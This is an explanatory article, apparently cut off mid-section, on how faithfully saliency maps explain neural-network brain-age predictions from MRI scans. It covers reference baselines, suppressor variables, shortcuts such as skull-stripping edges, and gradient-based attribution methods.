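# How faithfully saliency maps explain brain-age predictions from MRI, and how to test them

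## Brain-age models and the claim a saliency map makes

Brain age is the age that a statistical model predicts for a person from a brain scan. The scan is usually a T1-weighted MRI, a three-dimensional image in which white matter appears bright, grey matter darker and the fluid in and around the brain almost black. Researchers train the model on healthy people and then apply it to others, on the idea that a brain that looks older than it is may be in worse health. The most accurate models are neural networks, often with millions of adjustable weights, and inspecting the weights doesn't reveal which features of a scan produced a given prediction. Many studies therefore include a saliency map, which scores every voxel (the 3D counterpart of a pixel) by its importance to the prediction. These scores can be wrong even when the network predicts age accurately.

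### Training a network to predict age

In *Do Transformers and CNNs Learn Different Concepts of Brain Age?*, Siegel, Kainmueller and colleagues (2025) took a fairly typical approach. They adapted a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network for image recognition, to three dimensions and trained it on 27,538 scans from UK Biobank, a British health study that has scanned tens of thousands of middle-aged and older volunteers. Each scan entered the network as a block of 160 × 192 × 160 voxels, about 4.9 million brightness values. A convolutional layer slides small cubes of weights, called filters, across the block. At every position, it multiplies each filter's weights by the values the filter covers and adds up the products. Later layers do the same to the output of earlier ones at coarser resolution, so their values depend on larger and larger parts of the brain. The last layer combines the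 remaining values into a single number, the predicted age.

The weights start out random. In each training step, the network predicts the ages of eight people, and the training program squares the difference between each prediction and the person's actual age. The program then calculates how a small change in each of the 46.2 million weights would alter the average squared error, and shifts them all slightly in the direction that lowers it. Siegel, Kainmueller and colleagues repeated this step 150,000 times, so the network processed each scan about 44 times. The only label on each scan was the person's age, and nothing in the procedure favours anatomy over any other property of the image that varies with age.

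Two measures of accuracy recur in this literature. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the miss in years, whatever its direction:

MAE = (1/N) Σ |predicted age − actual age|

R² compares the model with a trivial rule that assigns everybody the average age of the group:

R² = 1 − Σ (actual − predicted)² / Σ (actual − average)²

R² equals 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a model that does no better than predicting the mean age for everyone. On 1,172 healthy people whose scans were not used in training, the ResNet-50 reached an MAE of 2.66 years and an R² of 0.81.

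An MAE means little without the sample's age range, because even poor predictions have small errors when everyone is close in age. *Interpretable Brain Age Prediction Using White Matter Fiber Orientation Distributions* (2026) gives an example from diffusion MRI, another type of scan. The lowest error among the studies it compares, 3.51 years, came from a sample spanning only 23 years, in which predicted and actual age correlated at just 0.49. In *Generalizable and explainable deep learning for brain MRI* (Juglan, Ligero and colleagues, 2026), one network had an MAE of 6.3 years on UK Biobank volunteers aged 40 to 71, but its predictions correlated with actual age at 0.02, which means it had learned almost nothing about age.

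Good recent models have errors of two to three years on scans that resemble their training data. *Brain-PACE* (2026) reports an error of 2.64 years internally and about 2.2 years in two further cohorts. Errors are often larger on other scans. Juglan and colleagues' best network had an error of 2.66 years at a UK Biobank centre held out of training, but 5.0 to 5.8 years on three outside cohorts. In *Bias and generalizability of brain age prediction models*, Aguzin Parrilli and Belzunce (2026) tested four public models on four outside datasets. The two 3D convolutional networks, Pyment and BrainAgeNeXt, had the smallest errors, at 3.9 and 3.7 years.

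### What the brain-age gap is for

The brain-age gap is predicted age minus actual age. Researchers mostly treat the gap as model error in a healthy person, but they read a positive average gap in a group of patients as a sign that the disease has effects on the brain that overlap with those of ageing. Studies have found raised gaps in Alzheimer's disease, multiple sclerosis, schizophrenia and several other conditions. *Comparison of Brain Age With Standard MRI Assessment for Dementia Risk Stratification* applies the gap to people with subjective or mild cognitive impairment, and one of its two age estimates comes from a commercial tool with regulatory clearance. *Dimensional adversity, brain-age, & mental health* (2026) relates the gap to hardship and mental health in adolescents.

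Dementia studies usually use data from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a North American study that scans older people with normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease. Aguzin Parrilli and Belzunce tested four models on ADNI scans, and all four separated these groups by average gap. But they advise against interpreting one person's gap, because the models' predictions are biased towards the middle of the training age range. In healthy people, Pyment's average gap ranges from +1.8 years for those in their twenties to −6.9 years for those in their eighties. An 85-year-old patient with a gap of zero may therefore have a brain that looks about seven years older than those of healthy people the same age.

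A raised gap invites the question of which part of the brain raised it, and this is where the saliency map comes in.

### How preparation of the scans affects a map

Before training, software brings the scans into a common form, and some of the steps leave traces in the saliency maps. Skull-stripping sets everything outside the brain to zero, which stops the network from using the face, scalp or bone but also creates a sharp artificial edge around the brain.

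Registration aligns all scans to a common template so that a given position corresponds to roughly the same anatomy in each scan. Rigid registration only moves and rotates the head. Linear registration can also stretch it to a standard size. Nonlinear registration warps the brain locally until its structures line up, which removes some of the shape differences that ageing produces. Without that warping, the wall of one person's ventricle can fall where another person has white matter, and a saliency map averaged over both people blurs there.

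MRI scans need intensity scaling because their brightness has no fixed unit. Juglan and colleagues rescaled each scan to a mean of zero and a variance of one. A voxel value of zero then means average brightness, whereas in an unscaled skull-stripped scan it means empty background. This affects saliency methods that multiply by the voxel's value or measure contributions relative to an all-zero reference scan.

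### The sentence under the figure

The saliency figure in Aguzin Parrilli and Belzunce is a good specimen of the kind. It shows horizontal slices through the brain at six heights with a coloured overlay, averaged over the cognitively normal people in a dataset. Red marks voxels that contributed strongly and positively to the predicted age, blue those with a low or opposing contribution. An accompanying table ranks anatomical regions by their average score, and summed over the four datasets the right lateral ventricle comes first for both networks. The text concludes that the lateral ventricles are the most consistently relevant region, in line with earlier work that named ventricular enlargement among the "key anatomical drivers" of such predictions. (The ranking is less uniform than that. In the older ADNI group, BrainAgeNeXt's map puts both halves of the cerebellum, the third ventricle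 and a caudate nucleus above the lateral ventricles.)

Dartora, Marseglia and colleagues (2024), in *A deep learning model for brain age prediction*, averaged their maps over the whole sample, kept the highest 1% of values and concluded that regions around the ventricles, in the temporal lobe and in the insula matter most for predicting age. Gianchandani, Dibaji and colleagues (2023), in *Reframing the Brain Age Prediction Problem*, point out that the meaning of a map's colours depends on the method. In a map made by covering up parts of the scan, red marks regions that push the prediction above the person's age and blue marks those that push it below. In a map made from gradients, blue marks regions with little effect. They add that researchers designed most of these methods for classification, that applying them to regression is not straightforward, and that values cannot be compared directly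 between one person's map and another's.

Readers tend to remember a simplified conclusion, that the model relies on the ventricles, the fluid-filled chambers deep in the brain. This conclusion combines several claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

- **The map is faithful.** The network did use the ventricles for its predictions. Evidence for this has to come from the network, for example from changing the ventricles in a scan and recording what happens to the predicted age.
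- **The map is plausible.** It agrees with what people expect, such as the known anatomy of ageing. A comparison with the anatomical literature is enough to establish this, and it requires no knowledge of the network.
- **The ventricles age.** This is a claim about people. Measuring ventricles in people of different ages settles it, with no network and no map.

The ventricles do enlarge with age, so the claim about people is sound. This gives limited support to the claim about the network, because the cortex also shrinks with age and the hippocampus loses volume. Siegel, Kainmueller and colleagues argue that a network could in principle predict age from any of these changes or from a mixture of them. If the network ignores the ventricles, a map that highlights them is plausible but unfaithful. A faithful map may also highlight a region that does not age, either because the network uses it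 to cancel noise from another region (making it a suppressor variable) or because an artefact there happens to track age.

Conclusions about biology can depend on whether a saliency map is faithful or merely plausible. Aguzin Parrilli and Belzunce found that healthy ADNI volunteers have smaller ventricles than the norm for their age and that the models underestimate their ages. Because the ventricles rank first in the maps, they infer that the low predictions probably reflect slower ageing in an unusually healthy group, and not only the pull of predictions towards the middle. That inference needs a faithful map, because a merely plausible one would not connect the small ventricles to the low predictions.

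### Why looking at the map cannot show that it is faithful

The obstacle is that a model can learn shortcuts, which are features that predict the target in the available data for reasons unrelated to what the researchers want to measure. Brain scans contain many of them. *Robust brain age estimation from structural MRI with contrastive learning* (2025) notes that deep networks tend to overfit to differences between scanners and sites. If one site scans older people than another, a model can use the scanner's effects on the image to predict age.

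Movement is another candidate. Older adults move more in the scanner than young adults, and *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* shows the association between age and motion in UK Biobank. In *Investigating the impact of motion in the scanner on brain age predictions*, Moqadam, Dadar and Zeighami (2024) compared scans of 121 healthy young adults lying still, nodding a little and nodding a lot. Their model predicted ages 2.35 years higher for the same people in the scans with the most movement. That model was linear and used grey-matter density, but convolutional networks may be less affected. In *Examining the reliability of brain age algorithms*, the two deep networks, DeepBrainNet and Pyment, had errors of three or four years even on high-motion scans.

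Preparing the scans can also create a shortcut. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, trained networks to tell 990 ADNI scans of Alzheimer's patients from 990 scans of matched controls. The task was classification, not age prediction, but the scans and the type of network are similar. The networks were right 71% of the time with the skull left in and 82% with it removed. When the team reduced the stripped scans to pure black and white, which removes the texture of the tissue, accuracy stayed between 78% and 82%. They conclude that the networks were using the brain's outline, which skull-stripping had made conspicuous. It is unclear how far that outline is an artefact, since a shrinking brain also changes shape. The accuracy figures are stronger evidence than the heatmaps that place the cue at the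 brain's edge, because those heatmaps are themselves saliency maps.

If a brain-age map highlights the rim of the brain or an area outside it, either the method has put its scores in the wrong place or the network does use that region. The map looks the same in both cases. Dartora and colleagues offered each explanation once in the same study. The maps of their three networks trained on whole heads highlighted the area around the eyes, and they suggested that the networks might be using age-related changes in the eye sockets. The map of their network trained on skull-stripped scans highlighted an area outside the brain, near the cerebellum, and they suspected an artefact of the mapping method. Both explanations are reasonable, but neither follows from the maps. Average error rose from 2.67 to 3.08 years with stripped scans, which fits the idea that tissue outside the brain had helped, but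 those scans had also gone through extra processing.

A saliency map is not more reliable because it looks right. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, applied several methods to one brain-age network and compared patients with multiple sclerosis with matched controls. Two methods showed the ventricles as more important in the patients, and two others showed them as less important. These results can't both be correct accounts of what the network relied on, but a researcher with only one of the maps would have had no reason to doubt it. The same team suspects that layer-wise relevance propagation, a popular method, in its common settings tends to highlight high-contrast borders between fluid and tissue, such as those of the ventricles. Aguzin Parrilli and Belzunce made their maps with this method. Their maps may still be right, but the ventricles'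 place at the top of the ranking is weaker evidence than it appears.

Agreement between cohorts also does not prove that saliency maps are faithful. Juglan and colleagues found similar average maps in all four of their cohorts and took this as a hint that the network had learned general anatomy rather than the quirks of one dataset, though they cautioned that such maps need validation before anyone draws biological conclusions. A method that favours certain structures in any brain scan would produce the same agreement. Two of their results are compatible with this explanation. The maps stayed similar even though the error roughly doubled outside UK Biobank, and the network they trained to recognise sex produced maps centred on much the same regions as the one for age.

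The same applies to networks that predict other continuous quantities from brain scans. Siegel, Cole and colleagues trained networks on several, including the volume of single structures, the thickness of patches of cortex and the total load of white-matter lesions, for which R² reached 0.93. The sizes of brain structures vary together, so a network can estimate the volume of the hippocampus from the size of the ventricles without measuring the hippocampus. If its saliency map then highlights the ventricles, the map may be faithful or it may be an artefact, and knowing where the hippocampus lies does not help to decide which.

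## Deciding what the map has to explain

Before testing whether a saliency map is faithful, researchers have to decide what it should explain. If a network predicts an age of 65, the map could explain why the prediction is 65 rather than 55, the prediction for an average person in the study, or rather than 60, the person's actual age. A region that counts towards a higher age in one comparison can count towards a lower age in another.

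### Why a predicted age needs a reference

The choice of a reference value is easy to overlook in classification. A network that separates Alzheimer's patients from healthy people usually outputs a score, and the classification changes when the score crosses a fixed threshold. Explaining the score relative to that threshold explains why the network chose "patient" over "healthy", so the researcher doesn't have to choose a reference. A predicted age has no such threshold. The researcher could use zero, but that would explain why a brain looks 65 rather than newborn, which few people want to know.

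Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, argue that the user should therefore name a reference value as part of the question. In their example, two bidders at an auction offer 1,100 and 900, and the item sells for 1,100. Relative to a price of zero, the bidders share the credit about equally, because either of them alone would have raised the price far above zero. But if the seller won't accept less than 1,000, the reference becomes 1,000, and the first bidder alone accounts for the extra 100.

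Regression also has an advantage over classification, which is that the output has a unit. A method can share out the difference between prediction and reference so that

sum of all contributions = predicted age − reference age

and a region with a score of +2 then accounts for two years. Letzgus and colleagues call this property conservation and recommend methods that have it. It is necessary but not sufficient, since anyone can rescale a bad map until its scores add up to the right total.

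### A worked example

Suppose a model predicts age from just two volumes in millilitres, V for the ventricles and H for the hippocampus:

predicted age = 80 + 0.5V − 10H

The numbers are invented, but it is realistic that larger ventricles raise the prediction and a larger hippocampus lowers it. A person with V = 40 and H = 3.5 gets a prediction of 80 + 20 − 35 = 65. The average person, with V = 30 and H = 4.0, gets 80 + 15 − 40 = 55. In a linear model, each feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the baseline value.

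| | Ventricles | Hippocampus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution against a zero baseline (predicted age 80) | 0.5 × 40 = +20 | −10 × 3.5 = −35 | −15 |
| Contribution against the average brain (predicted age 55) | 0.5 × 10 = +5 | −10 × (−0.5) = +5 | +10 |
| Gradient, in years per millilitre | 0.5 | −10 | – |

The sign of the hippocampus's attribution depends on the baseline. Compared with the zero baseline, a brain with no ventricles or hippocampus, this person's 3.5 ml of hippocampus lowers the prediction by 35 years. Their hippocampus is also half a millilitre smaller than the average brain's, which raises the prediction by 5 years when the average brain is the baseline. Both figures are correct, but only the second helps explain why this brain looks ten years older than the average one.

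Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, make the same point about linear models in general. Multiplying each weight by the feature's value is the right way to divide up a prediction only if the baseline is zero, even though it looks like the only possible way. The need for a baseline comes from the question being asked, so using a simpler model doesn't remove it.

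### Sensitivity is a different quantity from contribution

The gradient needs no baseline. It measures sensitivity, or how much the prediction would change if one input changed slightly. In the example, the prediction is twenty times as sensitive to a 1 ml change in the hippocampus as to a 1 ml change in the ventricles. Yet the two contribute equally when the baseline is the average brain, because this person's ventricles differ from the average by 10 ml and the hippocampus by only 0.5 ml.

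The gradient of a linear model is the same for everyone, so it can't explain why one person's predicted age is 65 and another's is 55. In a neural network, the gradient varies from scan to scan, but it still only describes how a small change to a scan would affect the prediction and doesn't explain why two people's predictions differ.

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, measured how far sensitivities and contributions can diverge. They trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that behave like a simplified version of chaotic weather, and applied seven explanation methods to it. Sensitivities were almost uncorrelated (−0.08 to 0.02) with the contributions from methods that have a built-in reference. Methods of the same kind mostly agreed. For instance, multiplying the gradient by the input gave scores that correlated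 at 0.95 with those from two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation.

Two maps can therefore disagree without either being wrong. This may partly explain why layer-wise relevance propagation and SmoothGrad gave conflicting results for the ventricles in multiple sclerosis, as Siegel, Cole and colleagues reported. Layer-wise relevance propagation measures contributions, while SmoothGrad averages gradients and so measures sensitivity. But this difference is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because DeepLift also measures contributions, relative to an explicit reference, and its result matched SmoothGrad's.

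### What absolute values hide

Researchers often drop the signs of the scores before they display or average a map. Suppose a second person has the same ventricles as the first (V = 40) but a large hippocampus (H = 4.5). The model predicts 80 + 20 − 45 = 55, the average. Against the average brain, the contributions are +5 for the ventricles and −5 for the hippocampus. Without their signs, both are 5, as they are for the first person, so the two people would have identical maps even though their predicted ages differ by ten years. The second person's map would also not show that the two effects cancel.

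Higgs and colleagues found that the sign of the values separated the kinds of method most clearly. When they compared only magnitudes, the correlation between sensitivities and contributions rose to as much as 0.35. Taking absolute values can therefore make maps of different quantities look more alike than they are.

A practical reason to average magnitudes is that, in a linear model, signed contributions measured against the sample average cancel out over the sample, leaving the group map blank. A map of average magnitudes avoids this, but it can only show which regions make the predictions vary, not whether a region raises or lowers predicted age.

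### A reference age does not determine a reference scan

Suppose the first person in the example is actually 60, which makes the brain-age gap +5. A map of the gap has to explain why the model predicts 65 rather than 60, so it needs a baseline brain for which the model predicts 60, and many brains fit that description. With V = 30 and H = 3.5 as the baseline, the map attributes all five years to the ventricles. With V = 40 and H = 4.0, it attributes all five to the hippocampus. With V = 34 and H = 3.7, it attributes three years to the ventricles and two to the hippocampus. A 3D scan has millions of voxels instead of two volumes, so there are many more baselines to choose from.

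Letzgus and colleagues describe the same difficulty and warn that any single baseline can bias the explanation. Averaging the explanations over many suitable baselines reduces the bias but takes more computation.

Layer-wise relevance propagation has a different problem. It passes the prediction backwards through the network, layer by layer, without using a baseline scan. Subtracting 60 from the output only shifts a constant in the last layer, which leaves the map essentially unchanged. Letzgus and colleagues propose either retraining the network to predict the difference from the reference value, or a method they call restructuring, which rewrites the last layers without changing the predictions. Restructuring subtracts from each neuron in the last hidden layer whatever exceeds a common level, and sets that level so that the subtracted parts together account for the reference value. This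 leaves the finer variation around the reference to be explained.

They tested both remedies on five small datasets with 4 to 13 features, where it was feasible to compute Shapley values, which take a lot of computation but are a theoretically well-founded way to divide a prediction among its features. Compared with simply rescaling the original scores, restructuring reduced the squared deviation from the Shapley values by more than 22% and retraining by 17%. These gains are moderate, and the datasets have far fewer features than a brain scan.

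Their demonstration with faces is closer to brain-age prediction. They trained a network to predict age from about 20,000 photographs and explained its predictions relative to ages of 10, 40 and 80. For a 96-year-old, the whole face counted towards a higher age when the reference was 10, but mainly the area around the eyes did when it was 80. A 50-year-old's photograph had few strong scores relative to 40. In a baby's photograph, the hat became more important as the reference age rose, perhaps because it resembled white hair. They conclude that a nearby reference is often more informative than a distant one. The arithmetic of the example supports this, but the face demonstration rests on three photographs judged by eye.

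### When the network predicts age through bins

Some networks treat age prediction as classification. They divide the age range into bins, output a probability for each bin, and predict the average of the bin centres weighted by these probabilities. A researcher can then make a saliency map for either the probability of one bin or the weighted average, and the two maps mean different things.

A map for the bin at 65 explains why the network favoured this bin over all the others. Features typical of a 55-year-old and features typical of a 75-year-old both lower the bin's probability and get negative scores, so the map doesn't show which features make the brain look older. The scores are also in units of probability, or of the raw output it is computed from, rather than in years.

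Letzgus and colleagues object more generally that many functions can share the same decision threshold but differ widely away from it. Explaining a decision such as "over 50" may therefore misrepresent how much each feature adds to a predicted age of 80. They also trained a classifier to sort the face photographs into over and under 50, and its maps didn't show the distinctions that had appeared when they changed the reference age. They tested only one two-class network and no brain scans, so the comparison doesn't show how much detail a brain-age network with many narrow bins would lose.

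The simplest option is to explain the weighted average. It is one number in years, like the output of any other regression network, and it again needs a reference.

### Choosing a baseline scan

Mamalakis and colleagues examined how the choice of baseline affects the explanation of a network's prediction. They trained the network on yearly temperature maps of the Earth, each with 10,512 pixels, to predict the global mean temperature with natural fluctuations removed. It predicted 15.4 °C for the 2022 map from one climate simulation, and they explained this prediction against four baselines.

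| Baseline | Prediction for the baseline | Regions that the maps emphasised |
|---|---|---|
| All-zero map | about 0 °C | A broad belt between 55° south and 55° north |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | Mid-latitude land and ocean, including the Himalayas |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | North Pacific and Southern Ocean, with weak negative scores |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | Most of the globe, with negative scores |

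Mamalakis and colleagues found that the Himalayas mattered a great deal with a nineteenth-century baseline and little with a baseline of zero. Their two attribution methods produced almost identical maps when given the same baseline. In this case the baseline mattered far more than the method, though the network was small and the task close to linear.

Several saliency methods have an implicit baseline. Multiplying the gradient by the input implies an all-zero baseline, as does layer-wise relevance propagation in its simpler forms. Any voxel with a value of zero then gets a score of zero, whatever its role in the prediction. In an unscaled T1 scan, the fluid in the ventricles is dark, with values close to zero, so gradient times input gives it scores near zero even if the network relies on the size of the ventricles. After the scan is scaled to a mean of zero, the same fluid has values well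 below zero and can get large scores. Preprocessing can therefore change what the map explains, even when the code for the map stays the same.

Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, found comparable failures in medical classification. In recordings of pressure in the gullet, the absence of normal pressure waves is one sign of disease. An all-zero baseline also lacks these waves, so the contributions vanish where that sign appears. Blurred images and random noise are no better in principle, because the network has never processed anything like them and may respond erratically. Randomly chosen training images are realistic, but their anatomy differs from the patient's everywhere, including in places unrelated to the disease.

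Geiger and colleagues instead use a generated healthy version of the patient's own image as the baseline. On synthetic data where they knew the correct healthy version, the maps got steadily worse as the baseline moved from that version towards zero. They also report better maps on three medical datasets. The counterpart for brain age would be the same person's brain at a different age, either generated by a model or taken from an earlier scan. Generating the scan adds a second model, whose errors can enter the map. Using an earlier scan avoids this, but the map then explains only what changed the predicted age between the two visits.

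The average brain is an easier choice and often a sensible one, but averaging blurs the cortex because different people's folds don't line up even after registration. Contributions measured against an average brain may therefore partly reflect the difference between a sharp image and a blurred one.

### Features that help without carrying information about age

A suitable baseline doesn't settle what a high score implies about ageing. Suppose a scan yields two measurements:

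x1 = age signal + head size

x2 = head size

In a simple example, a model predicts age from two measurements, x1 and x2. The first is an age signal in years plus head size, and the second is head size alone. Head size is measured as a deviation from the average, converted to years, and is unrelated to age. The best model is x1 − x2, because the subtraction removes head size and leaves the age signal. This model gives the two measurements weights of equal strength, +1 and −1, although x2 can't predict age on its own. A feature like x2 is called a suppressor variable.

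Two people with the same age signal can get very different maps. In this example, both have an age signal of 65, and the average brain they are compared with has an age signal of 55 and a head size of 0. The first person has a large head (+10), so x1 is 75 and x2 is 10, and their contributions are +20 and −10. The second has a small head (−10), so x1 is 55 and x2 is −10. Here x1 contributes nothing, because it equals the average, and x2 contributes +10. The second person's map would therefore attribute the entire ten-year difference to x2, a measurement that has nothing to do with ageing.

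The example follows one by Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, with two recording channels and a disturbance such as the heartbeat. In another of their examples, the first channel correlates with the target at 0.83 and the second at only 0.04. The best linear combination of the two correlates with the target at 0.92, and it gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used such weights to locate a brain function could cut in the wrong place, and they expect nonlinear models to have the same problem.

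Their remedy for linear models is to replace each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the head-size example, the output is the age signal. Its covariance with x1 equals the signal's variance, and its covariance with x2, the suppressor, is zero, so x2 disappears from the map.

### Whether a map should show suppressors

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, turned this into a requirement that a method should mark a feature as important only if the feature is statistically associated with the target. They argue that readers take this association for granted, so if a map for a neurological disease highlights a brain region, people will discuss the region as a correlate or even a cause of the disease.

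They then tested whether common methods meet the requirement. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 small images for each of several signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. The two left corners of each image contained class information. A disturbance covered the upper left and upper right corners, so the upper right was useful only for removing the disturbance from the upper left. Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, SHAP (an approximation of Shapley values) and several other methods all marked the upper right corner in their average maps, even when classification was nearly perfect. The covariance approach and a few related methods did not mark it.

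*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) confirms the pattern by calculation for a problem with two features. Several popular methods can't give the suppressor a score of zero when the features are correlated, and only a handful give it exactly zero. Both works concern linear classification. Wilming and colleagues say the effect's size in practice is hard to estimate and probably differs between fields.

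Siegel, Cole and colleagues take the opposing view, that a map should show whatever the model uses. They say that explanations should ideally be judged against the features the model relied on, and they count an accurate picture of a shortcut as a truthful explanation. The head-size model does rely on x2. If a new scanner distorts x2 by five units and leaves x1 intact, every prediction will be off by five years, and a map that leaves out x2 would not show the cause.

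The covariance approach can also err by highlighting features that the model ignores. If a third measurement tracked age perfectly but had a weight of zero in the model, its covariance with the output would be high, so the map would highlight it. Wilming and colleagues accept that a model may use only some of the features associated with the target, and they suggest keeping only those that influence the model. They grant that influence alone can be worth knowing, for instance when debugging.

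Their strongest reply is about what "use" means. The weight of −1 describes what happens if x2 rises while x1 stays the same. In real people, a larger head raises both measurements by the same amount, so the prediction doesn't change. The model therefore depends on the value of x2 but not on head size. An analysis that changes one input at a time and ignores how the inputs vary together will miss this.

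The two sides are mostly defending different claims. A map that highlights a suppressor is faithful, and marking it down for that would be a mistake, but it is poor evidence about ageing. This matters in practice for brain scans because networks also need suppressors to predict the corrected brain measurements used to test saliency maps.

An association with age also doesn't make a region biologically meaningful. Head motion is associated with age and would pass the test, but it is a shortcut. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature salience* that relying on a shortcut can make a model fail on new data, whereas using a suppressor often improves the model.

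A saliency map may also highlight an uninformative region that is not a suppressor. Clark and colleagues trained networks to tell cats from dogs and added a translucent watermark to some of the pictures. Five attribution methods highlighted the watermark whether, in training, it had been a clue to the animal, had appeared equally often with cats and dogs, or had been absent. Its presence in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance of that area, while its role in training explained at most 3%. A high score may therefore reflect a conspicuous edge in the image rather than anything the network has learned.

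### What to write down before computing a map

The first entry is whether the map explains the predicted age or the brain-age gap. A person's actual age is not part of the scan, so subtracting it leaves every gradient unchanged, and a sensitivity map is the same for both. Contributions, however, add up to the gap only if the network predicts the person's actual age for the baseline scan. It often won't do so for a typical scan from a healthy person of the same age, because its predictions are biased towards the middle of the age range. With Pyment, the contributions for an 85-year-old with a gap of zero would add up to about +7 years against a typical peer. Comparing the person with a typical peer is usually more useful, but it doesn't explain the raw gap.

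The next choice is between sensitivity, which suits questions about what a small change in the scan would do, and contribution, which suits questions about why this person's predicted age differs from someone else's. For contribution, the record should include how the baseline was made, how its intensities were scaled and what age the network predicts for it. Higgs and colleagues recommend reporting the baseline with every attribution. Mamalakis and colleagues add that a comparison of methods needs the same baseline throughout, since otherwise a difference between baselines can be mistaken for a difference between methods. The baseline's predicted age also allows a quick check, because the scores from a method with the conservation property must add up to the difference between the predictions for the scan and the baseline.

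The last entry records whether the scores keep their signs and, if not, whether they lose them before or after averaging. A complete record might read: "Predicted age; signed contributions in years; baseline is the average registered scan of 200 healthy people within two years of the person's age, scaled like the input; the network predicts 61.3 years for this baseline."

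## Computing the map: the main methods and their settings

Most methods for computing a saliency map use backpropagation, which in training works backwards through the network to find how a small change in each weight would alter the error. For a saliency map, it finds how a small change in each voxel would alter the predicted age. The methods differ in where they take these derivatives, what they multiply them by and which they discard.

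Siegel, Cole and colleagues took usage counts from two surveys of medical imaging. In brain imaging, Grad-CAM and closely related methods were used most, 23 times in one survey and 9 in the other, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), with 5 and 3 uses. SmoothGrad appeared once. The counts cover every kind of brain-imaging task, so they don't show which method suits regression.

In the formulas below, f(x) is the predicted age for scan x, xᵢ is the brightness of voxel i, and ∂f/∂xᵢ is the gradient at that voxel.

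### Plain gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation

The plain gradient takes one backward pass per scan and gives each voxel the score

score = ∂f/∂xᵢ

Munroe, da Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, describe two weaknesses of the gradient map. It is noisy, because voxels of similar brightness can have very different gradients. It also misses features whose effect has levelled off, a problem known as saturation. Suppose a network adds half a year to the predicted age for every millilitre of ventricle volume up to 40 ml and nothing beyond that. For a person with 60 ml, the gradient is zero, even though their ventricles raise the predicted age by 5 years compared with an average volume of 30 ml.

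The plain gradient can also highlight the empty background of skull-stripped scans. *Anatomic Interpretability in Neuroimage Deep Learning* (Guo, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2024) applied seven methods to a convolutional brain-age network with an average error of 3.3 years. The plain gradient produced broad, diffuse scores outside the brain and far weaker ones inside it. The gradient measures how the prediction would change if a voxel's brightness changed, and brightening a background voxel might well alter the prediction. Training does nothing to suppress that response, because the background is black in every scan.

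Guo and colleagues also tried a masked gradient, which sets all scores outside the brain to zero. The remaining scores highlighted the ventricles, the hippocampal region and the cortical surface. Masking makes the map readable, but it can hide relevant sensitivity. Some voxels just outside the brain would be tissue if the brain were slightly larger, so sensitivity there may mean that the network uses the brain's outline.

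SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging. It adds random noise to the scan N times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy and takes the mean:

score = (1/N) Σₙ ∂f/∂xᵢ at (x + noiseₙ)

Siegel, Cole and colleagues used a noise level of 0.1 and 20 copies, the defaults of their software. The noise level is usually the standard deviation of the noise as a fraction of the range between the darkest and brightest voxels, so a few extremely bright voxels can increase the noise everywhere. In some programs, it is the standard deviation itself, so a methods section should state which definition applies.

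More copies give a cleaner map, but going from 20 to 80 copies takes four times as long and only halves the remaining random error. More noise also smooths the map, but it makes the copies less like the images the network was trained on. Neither setting fixes saturation. In the ventricle example, the average gradient stays near zero unless the noise is large enough to take the volume below 40 ml.

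SmoothGrad averages ordinary gradients, so it could have the same problem with the background. But in the tests by Siegel, Cole and colleagues, its scores mostly fell in the right regions, which suggests that the problem depends on the network as well as the method. They prefer SmoothGrad partly because it needs no baseline. This is convenient, but it limits SmoothGrad to questions about sensitivity.

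Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass itself. Most convolutional networks contain ReLUs, functions that let positive values through and replace negative ones with zero. An ordinary backward pass blocks the gradient wherever the ReLU's input was negative. Guided backpropagation also blocks it wherever the gradient itself is negative:

passed gradient = gradient, if the input and the gradient are both positive; otherwise 0

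Guided backpropagation produces crisp images, but it suits a classifier better than an age model. If a feature in the last hidden layer lowers the predicted age, its gradient is negative, and the method discards everything that contributed through that feature. The map shows only pathways that raise the prediction at every ReLU. A large, youthful hippocampus could lower the predicted age by several years and not appear on the map. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, guided backpropagation also put its scores outside the brain, as did guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation output by a Grad-CAM map.

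### Input times gradient

Input times gradient multiplies each voxel's gradient by its brightness:

score = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

For a network, this only approximates the contribution relative to an all-zero scan, because the gradient may change between the actual scan and the all-zero one. In the saturated example, the score is zero, as it is for the plain gradient.

Multiplying the gradient by the input image sets the scores to zero wherever the background is zero, so the map looks tidier than the plain gradient without an explicit mask. It also nearly erases the scores in the ventricles, where the fluid is dark, and gives a white-matter voxel a higher score than a darker grey-matter voxel with the same gradient.

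Guo and colleagues' maps fit this account. Input times gradient and integrated gradients, both with a reference of zero, gave their strongest scores around the ventricles. The masked gradient, which involves no multiplication, and gradient SHAP, which uses other people's scans as the reference, gave stronger scores inside the ventricles. Guo and colleagues discuss such differences mainly as a matter of how well each method captures ageing. But if the fluid's values are close to zero, the formulas alone would produce this difference, even with no difference in what the network uses.

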